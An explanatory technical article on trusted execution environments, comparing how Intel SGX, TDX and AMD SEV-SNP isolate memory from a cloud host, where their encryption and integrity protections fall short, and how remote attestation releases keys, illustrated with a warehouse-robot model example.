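# Trusted execution environments (Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV): what they guarantee and where they fail

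## What is a trusted execution environment, and what is it for?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program or a virtual machine from all other software on the same computer, including the operating system. It lets someone run code on a machine that another party controls, keep the data secret and unaltered while the code works on it, and get evidence from the processor about which code is running. The main examples on servers come from two companies. Intel makes SGX (Software Guard Extensions) and TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), while AMD makes SEV (Secure Encrypted Virtualization), whose current version is SEV-SNP. The industry sells the use of these features as "confidential computing".

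Disk encryption protects data in storage, and TLS, the encryption behind secure web pages, protects it as it crosses a network. But a processor computes on plain data, so a program normally decrypts what it needs into the computer's memory. Anyone who can read that memory can read the data, and on a rented server, several parties besides the customer can do so.

### Who can read a rented server's memory

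Processors run software at different levels of privilege, and Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* describes four on a typical cloud server. Applications run at the lowest level. Above them is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which divides memory and processor time among the applications. Above the kernel is the hypervisor, which splits one physical machine into several virtual machines (VMs), each with its own operating system. The highest level is reserved for firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine and later handles tasks such as fan control. Code at each level can read and change everything at the levels below, so a program's security depends on all the software at the levels above it.

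Suppose a company makes warehouse robots, and a learned model uses each robot's camera images to control its motors. The company stores and improves the model on rented servers and puts a copy on every robot it sells. The company doesn't want anyone else to obtain the model, which was expensive to make, or to alter it, because it moves heavy machinery around people.

On the rented server, the company controls its application and the operating system inside its own VM. The cloud provider controls the hypervisor, the operating system beneath it and the firmware, which together make up the host. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article about AMD's technology in *Communications of the ACM*, compares the customer to a tenant who expects the landlord not to go through the drawers. Ordinary hardware does not enforce that expectation. A bug in the provider's software, a malicious employee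 or a stray crash dump could expose the model, often without leaving the customer any sign. Providers respond with background checks and access audits. These measures are administrative, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out, and they do not change the hypervisor's technical access.

### What a TEE changes

A TEE is an exception to the rule that more privileged software can access everything below it. The hypervisor still decides which VM runs and how much memory each one gets, but it cannot read protected memory or change it undetected. The processor enforces this by encrypting that memory with keys the host never has and by checking attempts to access or remap it.

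The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the standard industry reference, defines a TEE by three properties. Data confidentiality means unauthorized parties cannot view data while the TEE is using it. Data integrity means they cannot add, remove or alter that data, and code integrity means the same for the running code. For the robot maker, confidentiality keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) from leaking out of memory. Integrity ensures that the program computes with the weights the company supplied. The definition requires only "a level of assurance" of each property, so products that qualify as TEEs can differ a good deal in strength.

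These protections don't help if the host can leave them switched off without the company knowing. The company can check using remote attestation, in which the processor sends it a signed report identifying the TEE's version and the measurement of what is running inside. The measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded into the TEE, and it changes if anyone alters even one bit of them. The company computes the expected hash from its own copy of the software and compares the two. It also checks the report's signature, which traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

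The host loads the first code into the TEE and can read that code while loading it. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI therefore advises customers to keep secrets out of the initial software and deliver them afterwards. The robot maker would start with a small loader that contains nothing confidential. The processor measures the loader as the host loads it. Once running, the loader requests an attestation report and sends it to a key server that the company controls. If the report passes the server's checks, the server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, and the loader decrypts the model there. If the host tampers with the loader, the measurement changes and the server does not send the key.

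The company must still rely on the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A TEE shrinks the TCB from the entire host to the processor, the manufacturer's firmware and whatever the customer chose to run inside the TEE. This also concentrates the risk because, as Asad and colleagues put it, the customer trades trust in many parties for trust in one, the chip's manufacturer. The customer's own mistakes stay in the TCB as well. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't check its quality, so a loader with an exploitable bug will still attest successfully.

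Whether a TEE is "secure" also depends on its threat model, meaning the attackers and attacks it should withstand. No current hardware TEE protects availability, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium. The host can always stop the program by turning off the machine.

### Enclaves and confidential VMs

SGX protects part of a single application. The developer splits the program in two and places the sensitive part in an enclave, a protected region of the application's memory. Costan and Devadas give the example of a service that processes medical images. The code that decrypts and analyzes the images goes into the enclave, while the code that receives and stores the encrypted files stays outside. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential VM.

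An enclave can have a very small TCB, which leaves fewer places for a fatal bug, but developers have to rewrite their applications to get this benefit. Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* that programmers must identify every sensitive variable, because any they leave outside the enclave is exposed to the host. The first version of SGX also had only about 128 megabytes of protected memory for all enclaves on a machine, so a control model of several gigabytes could have run there only by constantly swapping data in and out. Some developers avoid the rewriting by using frameworks that put an entire application inside an enclave, but ANSSI observes that this loses the advantage of a small TCB.

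A confidential VM runs existing applications unchanged, which explains most of its success. But its TCB includes a complete operating system and anyone with legitimate administrative access to it. Many cloud customers deploy software with Kubernetes, which manages programs across large numbers of machines. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary management command to open a session inside a confidential VM and read sensitive data, even though the memory encryption is working as designed. The paper's solution is to release keys only to an attested application within the VM, which restores some of the finer boundary that SGX had.

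Sources disagree about whether enclaves or confidential VMs are more widely used. ANSSI wrote in October 2025 that enclaves were still more common in commercial deployments because they had been available for a decade. Two months later, Michaud and colleagues wrote that confidential VMs had taken over the cloud. They may be measuring different things, since ANSSI also expects most future development to go into confidential VMs.

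### From SGX to TDX

Intel introduced SGX in 2015 with its sixth-generation Core processors, which went into ordinary PCs. In 2019 it announced a second version that let enclaves add and release memory while running. According to Michaud and colleagues, Intel announced in 2022 that it would drop SGX from personal processors, starting with the 11th and 12th generations, and keep it only in the Xeon server line. PCs with the newer processors therefore lost the ability to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, because the licensed player software depended on SGX.

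AMD started by protecting whole virtual machines. SEV, which it announced in 2016 and shipped in 2017, gives each VM its own memory encryption key. In the original version, whenever a VM handed control back to the hypervisor, the contents of the processor's registers (its small internal working store) went into memory unencrypted. SEV-ES, for "Encrypted State", fixed this. *SEV-SNP Overview*, an AMD presentation by Singh, lists both versions as features of the first two generations of AMD's EPYC server processors.

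Neither SEV nor SEV-ES stopped a host from rearranging encrypted memory or restoring its old contents, and researchers demonstrated attacks that did so. AMD responded with SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), which adds hardware checks on memory integrity. AMD (2020) described the design in a January white paper, and the first processors to support it, third-generation EPYC, began shipping in early 2021. A rented server that offers only SEV or SEV-ES still lacks these checks.

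Intel published its own design for confidential VMs, TDX, in May 2021 and brought it to market in 2023 on fourth-generation Xeon processors. TDX still relies on an SGX enclave to sign its attestation reports, so SGX is part of TDX's TCB.

Arm's TrustZone, introduced in 2004 and common in phones and embedded devices, divides a processor into a "normal world" for the main operating system and a "secure world" with its own small operating system. ANSSI treats TrustZone as a separate kind of TEE because it does not provide the measurement and remote attestation that SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP offer.

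### Who uses them now

Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud all rent out VMs with SEV-SNP, usually to customers who handle financial, medical or other regulated data. TEEs also have uses besides secrecy. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes that researchers run the code behind a published result in a confidential VM and collect the attestation report, which ties the result to that code.

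The newest use is AI inference, the running of a trained model on users' requests. The user may want to keep the prompt secret, and the developer may want to protect the model. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's H100 and H200 have a confidential mode that works together with a TEE on the main processor. In September 2026 the Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its inference service for businesses, and said that neither it nor the cloud provider could see customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves the model, so that outside auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak anything. This is important because a measurement is of little use to customers who cannot find out what the measured code does.

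Private inference is still a small market. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as providers that use TEEs to stand out from competitors. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many model providers, TEE-based providers carry at most 0.5% of roughly 25 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. But the large laboratories are also moving toward private inference. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already published white papers about it.

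Reduced performance may be one reason for the slow start. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports slowdowns of only about 2% to 4% on standard benchmarks for general server work with SEV-SNP. Schambach and colleagues found a much larger slowdown for AI when they compared a language model with eight billion parameters running on an H200 GPU from an ordinary VM and from a TDX VM with the GPU in confidential mode. The throughput overhead was 63% at worst and fell to 35% as the server handled more requests at once. They tested one model on one machine, and other setups may do better.

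### Three attackers

The robot maker has three kinds of attacker to consider. One is a *malicious host*, meaning anyone who controls the hypervisor or the software beneath it, such as a dishonest employee of the cloud provider or an intruder. This attacker can choose which physical memory a VM gets, pause the VM at will, interrupt it at chosen moments and imitate the devices it talks to. Asad and colleagues call designing against such a host a worst-case specification. It doesn't assume that any particular provider is dishonest, and it also protects customers of honest providers whose systems someone else has taken over.

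*Another tenant* rents a different VM on the same machine and has no special rights. But the two VMs share parts of the processor, such as its caches, and one may learn something about the other through a side channel, which leaks information through timing, access patterns, power use or visible ciphertext. A tenant who breaks out of the VM into the hypervisor becomes a malicious host.

The last attacker is *a person with physical access*, who can open the case and reach the memory modules and the wiring between components. In a data center, this might be a technician or, if the provider is hostile, anyone it sends. ANSSI also lists the chip's manufacturer and its suppliers. No TEE can defend against them, because its security depends on the hardware they make.

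All this changes once the robot leaves the factory, because the customer who buys it keeps it for years, may administer its software, and can open it in private. A data center restricts physical access with locks and guards, but the robot's owner already has it. The robot maker also has fewer protections to choose from, since Intel and AMD now offer SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP only in server processors, which few robots have.

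## How do SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP protect memory from the host?

Intel and AMD both protect a TEE's memory with hardware access checks and encryption. Data is unencrypted inside the processor chip, so hardware checks control which software can access it there. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, calls these methods access rights-based isolation and cryptographic isolation. Intel's first design used very strong encryption, but it could not cover a server's memory. Later designs therefore use lighter encryption and depend much more on the access checks.

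The checks are hard to get right because the host still manages the memory. A processor divides memory into pages, usually of 4 KB, and looks up the location of each page in page tables. For a virtual machine (VM), it uses two sets of tables. The VM's operating system keeps tables that translate a program's addresses into the VM's addresses. The hypervisor keeps tables that translate the VM's addresses into locations in physical memory, and a cloud provider needs these to divide one machine's memory among its customers.

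Asad and colleagues describe four ways a malicious host can abuse its page tables without decrypting anything. In remapping, the host points one of the VM's addresses at a different page, so a program in the VM reads the wrong data. In aliasing, the host points two addresses at the same page, so writing to one silently changes the other. In replay, it saves the encrypted contents of a page and puts them back after the program has updated them. In corruption, it overwrites a page with random bytes, which decrypt to garbage that can crash the program or make it misbehave.

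### Enclave pages in SGX

A machine with SGX sets aside one continuous range of memory when it starts, and enclaves can use only the pages in that range. If other software tries to read the range, the processor returns a fixed value instead of the contents. It also blocks writes from other software.

The operating system still maintains the page tables for enclaves, so the processor keeps its own record, the Enclave Page Cache Map, inside the protected range. For each page, the map lists the enclave that owns it, the address where it should appear, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it. The processor compares the operating system's translation with this record and blocks the access if they differ. This prevents remapping and aliasing, because each page has one owner and one correct address.

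Other software can enter an enclave only at points the enclave's developer has defined. If an interrupt arrives while the enclave is running, the processor saves the enclave's registers in protected memory before handing control to the operating system.

A dishonest operating system could swap an enclave page out to ordinary memory and later bring back an outdated copy. The Linux kernel documentation describes special protected pages that each hold up to 512 version numbers for swapped-out pages. The processor does not load an outdated copy because its version number is wrong.

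### The original encryption engine

These checks apply only to requests that pass through the processor, so someone who reads or changes the memory modules directly bypasses them. Intel designed the first version of SGX to withstand such attacks too. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the hardware it used.

The processor moves data to and from memory in 64-byte lines. The engine gives each protected line a 56-bit counter, which takes a new value every time the processor writes the line. To encrypt a line, the engine runs the line's address and current counter through AES, the standard encryption algorithm, and combines the output with the data. The same data therefore gives a different ciphertext at every address and after every write.

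The engine also computes a 56-bit authentication tag for each line, a kind of checksum that depends on a secret key, the ciphertext, the address and the counter. When the processor reads the line back, the engine recomputes the tag. If the tags don't match, it discards the data and locks the memory controller, and the machine has to restart with new keys. An attacker without the key can only guess the tag. Gueron estimates that an attacker who could restart the machine and guess once every millisecond would need about two million years on average to succeed.

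The tag provides integrity but not freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the last value written. An attacker could copy a line with its tag and counter, wait for the program to update the line, and then restore all three, which would still match. The engine therefore has to protect the counters, but there are far too many to keep on the chip.

Intel's solution was a tree of counters. The engine packs eight counters into a 64-byte line, along with a tag for that line. It computes the tag using a counter one level up, which changes whenever any of the eight changes. It packs the counters at that level in the same way, and repeats this at each level up to the top. The top level sits in 4 KB of memory on the chip, where nobody outside can alter it.

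If the attacker restores an old line with its old tag and counter, the line that contains the old counter no longer matches its own tag, because the counter above it has since increased. The attacker can restore that line as well, but then the mismatch appears one level higher. The top counter is on the chip, where the attacker cannot restore it, so the check fails.

Gueron argues that SGX needs freshness because an attacker could otherwise defeat attestation. The attacker could load a forged enclave, record its encrypted code, load the genuine enclave in the same place, and then write the recorded code over the genuine code. The forged program would run while the processor reported the identity of the genuine one. Even with the engine's protection, someone watching the memory can see which lines change and when.

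### Why freshness is expensive

A counter tree needs more levels as the memory grows. An idealised tree might have one counter for every 64-byte line and eight branches at each level. A protected range of 128 MB contains 2²¹ lines, or about two million. Because 8⁷ equals 2²¹, seven levels bring them all under a single counter at the top. A server with 1 TB of memory has 2³⁴ lines, or about 17 billion. Eleven levels would cover half of them, so this tree needs twelve.

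Intel's real tree had fewer than seven levels because the 4 KB on the chip holds many counters instead of one. Reading one line of data could still require fetching six lines from memory: the data, its tag and four levels of counters. The engine kept recently used counters in a small cache, which reduced this to two fetches in the best case. With the same 4 KB on the chip, a tree for 1 TB would have five more levels, raising the worst case to eleven fetches. Intel could have kept the tree short by storing more counters on the chip, but that storage grows in proportion to the memory it protects and would reach about 32 MB for 1 TB.

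The tree also takes up memory. Programs could use 96 MB of the 128 MB that the original SGX normally set aside, and most of the rest held tags and counters. At the same ratio, a server would lose 256 GB of every terabyte.

Gueron measured an average slowdown of 5.5%, ranging from 2.2% to 14%, for a program that plays the board game Go. This is a favorable case, because the whole program fit in the protected range and rarely had to leave the enclave. Programs that use more enclave memory slow down more. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021), Intel's account of how it adapted SGX for large servers, attributes this to the memory bandwidth that the tree consumes.

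Flatter trees would have less overhead. Researchers have designed some with 128 branches at each level, which would cover a terabyte in five levels instead of twelve. But Wilke notes that the industry did not adopt academics' improved designs. Intel and AMD instead gave up the tree and the freshness it provided.

### AES-XTS and deterministic encryption

TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX all encrypt memory with AES-XTS or its close relative AES-XEX. These modes need no counters and no tags. They work on blocks of 16 bytes, so a 64-byte line consists of four separate blocks. For each block, the processor computes a secret value called a tweak, which depends on the block's address. If P is the data, T the tweak and C the ciphertext, then

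C = AES(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where ⊕ stands for XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The tweak ensures that the same data looks different at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the machine restarts or the key changes. This is deterministic encryption.

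Suppose the robot maker's server uses one block to record whether the company has revoked a robot's access, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. The block holds 0, then 1, then 0 again. Someone who can see the encrypted memory might see a ciphertext starting with 7A, then one starting with C4, then the first one again. The observer can't decrypt either ciphertext without the key, but can tell that the value changed and then changed back. An observer who also knows what the block is for can guess that the robot's access was revoked and then restored.

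Intel (2026) acknowledges that someone who watches the memory over time can build a dictionary of ciphertexts for each block. A host that can read ciphertext can exploit such patterns as a side channel to recover secrets, including encryption keys. Software can make this harder by mixing random data into the block, but the random data must be new on every write. Mixing it in only once just makes the dictionary larger.

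Replacing the ciphertext can do more damage than watching it. For example, when the company revokes the robot's access, the block changes from 0 to 1. An attacker who kept a copy of the earlier ciphertext can then write it back into memory. The key and the address have not changed, so the processor decrypts the block without any error, the program reads 0, and the robot regains access. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares memory of this kind to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. Its owner can read every line but cannot tell whether the latest one is missing.

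AES-XTS does not detect altered data either. If an attacker flips one bit of the ciphertext, the whole 16-byte block decrypts to random-looking data, and the processor continues running with that data.

AES-XTS is adequate against someone who sees the memory only once. In a cold boot attack, for example, a thief cools the memory modules so that they keep their contents without power, then reads them in another computer. The thief can't watch the ciphertext change over time or put old data back into the running machine. A malicious host could do both, so designs that use AES-XTS need other mechanisms to stop it from reading or replacing the ciphertext.

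### Scalable SGX

Intel brought the server version of SGX, often called Scalable SGX, to its third-generation Xeon processors in 2021. Developers had started to put entire applications into enclaves and needed more than 96 MB. Scalable SGX drops the counter tree, encrypts with AES-XTS and supports up to 512 GB of enclave memory per processor. The protected range and the page checks work as before.

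Without the integrity tree, Intel had to find another way to handle some software attacks. The most serious uses a form of aliasing below the page tables. On a large server, the firmware configures how addresses map onto many separate memory modules. A malicious configuration could map two hardware addresses, one inside the protected range and one outside it, to the same physical memory. The host could then reach an enclave's data through the outside address, and the range check would not block it. In the original SGX, the encryption engine would have detected any change made this way.

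Johnson and colleagues describe two replacements. Server memory has spare bits for correcting errors, and Intel uses one to mark each 64-byte line that an enclave has written. If ordinary software reads a marked line, the processor returns a fixed value, so the host does not see the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote last, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX.

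The marking does not help if both addresses are inside the protected range, because a malicious enclave could use one of them to reach another enclave's memory. Johnson and colleagues write that no hardware can detect this while the machine is running. Trusted firmware therefore checks the whole protected range for duplicates each time the machine starts, before it enables SGX. The check assumes that the memory layout stays the same afterwards, but an attacker can change it with a memory interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

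In the same paper, Intel says that both the old and new versions protect confidentiality, integrity and freshness against software attacks. Against hardware attacks, the new version does not protect integrity or freshness, and it protects confidentiality only if the attacker cannot watch the data change.

Scalable SGX still protects one connection against replay, the link between processors. In a two-processor server, an enclave running on one processor may use memory attached to the other, and someone could tap the link that carries the data. Intel encrypts that traffic with counters and integrity checks. This adds much less overhead than protecting memory, because the processors at both ends of the link can keep count on the chip, while a memory module cannot keep a count that the processor could rely on.

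### TDX

A virtual machine needs more from the host than an enclave does. The hypervisor has to create it, schedule it, pass interrupts to it, and add and remove memory while it runs. Intel handles this with the TDX module, a layer of software between the hypervisor and the confidential VMs. The module runs in a processor mode that Intel created for it, and in a reserved range of memory that no other software or device can access. An Intel loader checks Intel's signature on the module before installing it.

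The hypervisor has to call the module to carry out its memory and scheduling decisions. Before control returns from a VM to the hypervisor, the module saves the VM's register contents in protected memory and clears the registers.

The TDX module also controls the page tables for each VM's private memory. Intel's original white paper on TDX describes how each VM divides its memory into a private part and a shared part, with the highest bit of an address showing which part it belongs to. The processor encrypts the page tables for private memory, called the secure page tables, with the VM's own key. The hypervisor directly controls the page tables for shared memory, which the VM uses to exchange data with the outside world, such as network traffic. The processor does not run code from shared memory, so the host cannot use it to inject instructions into the VM.

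When the hypervisor asks to add a page to a VM's private memory, the module checks a table that records the use of every page. It rejects the request if the page already belongs to another confidential VM or appears at a different address in the same one. This prevents aliasing through the page tables. The hypervisor can still ask the module to block a page temporarily, which it needs to do to manage memory. The hypervisor then learns when the VM next uses that page, and a malicious host can use this to track what the VM is doing.

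Each confidential VM has its own encryption key, which the processor generates at random and no software can read. Every memory request includes a key number in the upper bits of the address. TDX reserves some of these numbers for the TDX module and the confidential VMs. If the hypervisor tries to use a reserved number, the processor raises a fault. If a device tries to use one, the processor aborts the request.

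Like Scalable SGX, TDX has to compensate for the weaknesses of AES-XTS, and it has two modes for doing so. The default, according to De Meulemeester and colleagues, is logical integrity, which uses one ownership bit for each 64-byte line. The processor sets the bit when a confidential VM or the module writes the line and clears it when anything else does. If the host reads a line that belongs to a VM, it gets a fixed pattern. The host can overwrite the line, but this clears the bit, so when the VM next reads the line, the processor raises an error and the module shuts the VM down.

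The ownership bit shows who last wrote the line, but it can't reveal changes made outside the processor's normal write path, because those leave the bit as it was. Cryptographic integrity, the stronger mode, adds a 28-bit authentication tag to each line. The processor uses a secret key to compute the tag from the ciphertext, the address-dependent tweak and the ownership bit. A random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check. The tag is far weaker than the 56-bit tag of the original SGX, so the processor permanently disables a memory location after a failed check to prevent repeated guesses.

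Intel recommends cryptographic integrity against Rowhammer, an attack in which software accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. This mode stores its tags in space that the memory would otherwise use to correct errors, which makes the server less reliable.

Neither mode provides freshness against an attacker who can alter the memory modules. The 28-bit tag sits in the same memory as the data, and no integrity tree protects it, so an attacker can restore an old line with its old tag and pass the check. For physical attacks, Intel's 2026 paper rates integrity as "No" in logical mode and "Partial" in cryptographic mode, and replay protection as "No" in both. The original white paper describes only the cryptographic mode and says it offers some defense against attackers who modify or relocate memory contents. A customer who relies on that description needs to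 find out which mode the cloud provider has enabled.

### From SEV to SEV-SNP

AMD arrived at a similar level of protection through a series of fixes. Before SEV, AMD processors could encrypt a machine's memory with a single key. This helped if someone stole the memory modules, but the host's software could still read everything because the processor decrypted the data for any software that accessed it.

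SEV encrypts each VM's memory with a separate key. The secure processor (PSP) generates these keys at random and loads them into the memory controller through a connection that the hypervisor cannot use. The PSP is a small Arm processor on the same chip as the main cores. It starts before them and runs AMD's own firmware. If the hypervisor reads a VM's private memory, it gets only ciphertext.

The memory controller selects the key using an identification number sent with each request. The hypervisor assigns these numbers and could run one VM under another's number. AMD argued that the VM would then decrypt its own code with the wrong key and crash at once. According to Wilke, researchers showed that this was only partly true before SEV-SNP.

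SEV-ES encrypts the saved copies of a VM's registers, which SEV had left unprotected, and checks their integrity. The hypervisor sometimes needs a register's value, for example to imitate a device for the VM, so the VM selects which values to disclose and copies them into a page it shares with the hypervisor.

The host could still rearrange and overwrite encrypted memory. First-generation EPYC processors used fixed tweak values, which researchers worked out. Wilke and colleagues showed that a host could use them to copy ciphertext to a different address where it would decrypt to something useful. Given about 8 MB of memory with known contents, such as a standard Linux kernel, the host could reliably choose two of the 16 bytes in a block, which was enough to insert small pieces of code into a running VM. From the second generation onward, the processor generated new random tweaks at every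 start. Ciphertext copied to a different address then decrypted to garbage, but the host could still restore an old ciphertext at the same address.

SEV-SNP stops the host from doing this with the reverse map table (RMP), which records who owns each page of memory and who may access it. Each entry also records the VM address where the page should appear and whether the VM has accepted it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* describes the RMP's purpose as a one-to-one mapping between the machine's addresses and the VM's. The hypervisor keeps its own page tables, but the processor checks the address translations against the RMP whenever a VM uses private memory and whenever the host tries to write.

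To add a page to a VM, the hypervisor assigns it to the VM at a particular address, and the VM then accepts it with an instruction that the hypervisor cannot run on its behalf. Any new assignment by the hypervisor cancels the acceptance.

Suppose the robot maker's VM has stored part of its model at address A, in physical page X, and the host tries to make the VM read page Y instead. The host assigns page Y to the VM at address A and changes its page tables to match. The owner and address in the RMP are now correct, but the VM has not accepted page Y, so the processor interrupts the VM the next time it reads from A. The VM has already accepted a page at this address, so the host must have swapped it, and the safe response is to stop.

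The RMP also prevents aliasing, because each page has only one correct address. It prevents corruption and replay because the processor blocks the host from writing to a page that belongs to a VM. The host can take the page back and then write to it, but the VM would notice because it would have to accept the page again.

This protection also depends on the VM's software. If it accepts a page at the same address twice, Asad and colleagues explain, the host can switch between the two pages at will. Singh likewise describes SEV-SNP's security as a combination of hardware and software inside the VM. An operating system that mishandles page acceptance loses part of the protection, even if the processor works perfectly.

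The RMP takes up less memory than a counter tree. It needs 16 bytes for each 4 KB page, or 4 GB for a terabyte of memory, compared with 256 GB for the tags and counters of the original SGX. It is this small because it stores no information about the pages' contents. Asad and colleagues write that a VM reading a private page always gets either the value it last wrote or an error. This holds against the host's software, but someone who changes the memory modules directly can restore old data without affecting any RMP entry.

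The RMP sits in ordinary memory, and its own entries protect it from the host. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) point out in *RMPocalypse* that the table cannot protect itself while it is still being set up, so the secure processor has to guard it during that time.

### Ciphertext hiding

The RMP originally controlled only what the host could write. AMD let the host read a VM's encrypted memory because it considered the encryption sufficient, while Intel's ownership bit also blocked reads. Someone who watches the ciphertext change can learn a good deal from it, as the example with the revoked robot shows.

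AMD first protected the saved registers, whose contents are especially sensitive. A firmware update for SEV-SNP made the processor mix a fresh random value into the registers before encrypting them, so the same contents no longer produce the same ciphertext. For the rest of memory, newer AMD processors offer an optional feature called ciphertext hiding, in which the memory controller blocks everything except the VM from reading its ciphertext.

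The feature is optional. A customer can configure a VM to start only on a machine that has it enabled, and the attestation report shows whether it is active. On older processors, which don't have it, the customer's software has to avoid revealing patterns.

Ciphertext hiding also leaves the encryption unchanged. Third-generation EPYC processors use AES-XEX with a 128-bit key, and later ones can use AES-XTS with a 256-bit key. The longer key makes the cipher harder to break, but both modes are deterministic, so someone who taps the wires to the memory modules still sees repeated patterns.

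### Devices

Network cards, disks and graphics processors normally read and write memory without involving the main processor cores. If they could reach private memory, the host could program one of them to copy out or overwrite a VM's data. SEV-SNP therefore checks device requests against the RMP, and TDX refuses device requests that use a private key number.

A confidential VM has to exchange data with ordinary devices through shared memory, where the host can read and change everything. The VM must encrypt anything confidential before placing it there and check whatever it receives. The extra copying to and from shared memory also takes time. AMD's Trusted I/O, an option on its newest processors, lets a suitable device prove its identity to the VM and then access the VM's private memory directly. The customer must then also trust the device and its firmware.

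### How the designs compare

*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) contrasts TDX, which relies on a central software monitor, with SEV-SNP, which spreads the work across hardware checks and the secure processor. Software is easier to inspect and update than hardware, but it also tends to grow. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by Google and Intel, reports that version 1.5 of the TDX module added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0, much of it to support moving a running VM from one machine to another. The reviewers could read the module's source code, but not that of MCHECK, the Intel component that verifies the machine's configuration before TDX starts. AMD's customers similarly depend on the secure processor's firmware.

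The table shows what each design is meant to provide. "Host" covers attacks by the host's software and firmware. "Physical" covers attacks by someone who can watch or alter the memory modules while the machine is running. "Partial" confidentiality protects the data from someone who sees the memory once, but not from someone who watches it change.

| Design | Unit isolated | Trusted components | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
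|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | Enclave | Processor and its microcode; code in the enclave | Host: yes. Physical: yes | Host: yes. Physical: yes |
| Scalable SGX | Enclave | As above, plus the firmware that checks for aliases at startup | Host: yes. Physical: partial | Host: yes. Physical: no | Host: yes. Physical: no |
| TDX, logical integrity | Virtual machine | Processor and its microcode; TDX module, its loaders and MCHECK; the enclave that signs attestation reports; all software in the VM | Host: yes. Physical: partial | Host: yes. Physical: no | Host: yes. Physical: no |
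| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Virtual machine | Same as for logical integrity | Host: yes. Physical: partial | Host: yes, including Rowhammer. Physical: partial | Host: yes. Physical: no |
| SEV | Virtual machine | Processor and its microcode; secure processor and its firmware; all software in the VM | Host: memory only, not registers. Physical: partial | No | No |
| SEV-ES | Virtual machine | Same as for SEV | Host: memory and registers, but ciphertext visible. Physical: partial | Saved registers only | No |
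| SEV-SNP | Virtual machine | Same as for SEV | Host: yes, but ciphertext visible unless ciphertext hiding is on. Physical: partial | Host: yes. Physical: no | Host: yes. Physical: no |

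## What does a valid attestation report prove?

A valid attestation report proves that someone with a signing key from a genuine Intel or AMD processor signed a particular measurement and the version of the processor's firmware. Normally only the processor or its trusted software has that key, so the customer concludes that the measured program is running in a TEE with that firmware version. An attacker who steals the key can make this conclusion false. An attacker can also leave a genuine report intact but connect the customer to a different machine. Researchers demonstrated both attacks in 2026.

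### From launch to key release

Suppose the robot maker starts its loader in a confidential VM with SEV-SNP. The host passes the loader to the secure processor (PSP), which measures it before the VM starts. On an Intel server, the TDX module measures the loader.

An attacker could record a valid report, replace the loader, and then send the old report again. To prevent this, the company's key server sends the loader a nonce, a random number used only once. The loader creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key in protected memory. It then puts the nonce and a hash of the public key into a field of the report that software in the VM can fill with any value. The PSP adds the measurement, the VM's settings and the firmware versions, and signs the result.

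The key server checks the signature and looks for its own nonce, which shows that the report is new. It compares the measurement with the expected one and checks that the firmware is recent enough. It also checks the settings, because Intel and AMD both offer a debug mode in which the host can read a VM's memory. If every check passes, the server encrypts the model's decryption key with the loader's public key, so the host cannot read the decryption key when it relays the message.

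The signature is useful only if the company knows whose key made it. AMD's PSP signs with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which differs for every chip and firmware version. An AMD online service supplies a certificate for each VCEK, and the certificates lead back to a single AMD root key. The company gets the public half of the root key once, in advance. A cloud provider can also have its machines sign with its own key, which AMD's system delivers to the chip protected by the VCEK.

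Intel's procedure has an extra step. According to Schambach and colleagues, the VM gets a report from the TDX module and passes it to the quoting enclave, an SGX enclave on the same machine. The enclave signs the report with an attestation key to produce a quote. A second key, certified by Intel, signs the attestation key. The robot maker follows these signatures back to Intel, just as it would follow AMD's back to AMD.

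### Adding a GPU

If the model runs on a GPU, which is outside the main processor's TEE, the robot maker needs evidence about the GPU as well. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 can produce their own attestation reports, and the software that requests them runs inside the confidential VM.

When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from measurements of its own hardware and signs the public half with an identity key built into the chip. The VM later sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU uses the attestation key to sign a report containing the nonce and its current measurements. The software in the VM follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads the expected measurements for that GPU's driver and firmware and compares them with those in the report. The VM and the GPU also establish a shared key and encrypt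 the data that passes between them, because the host controls the connection.

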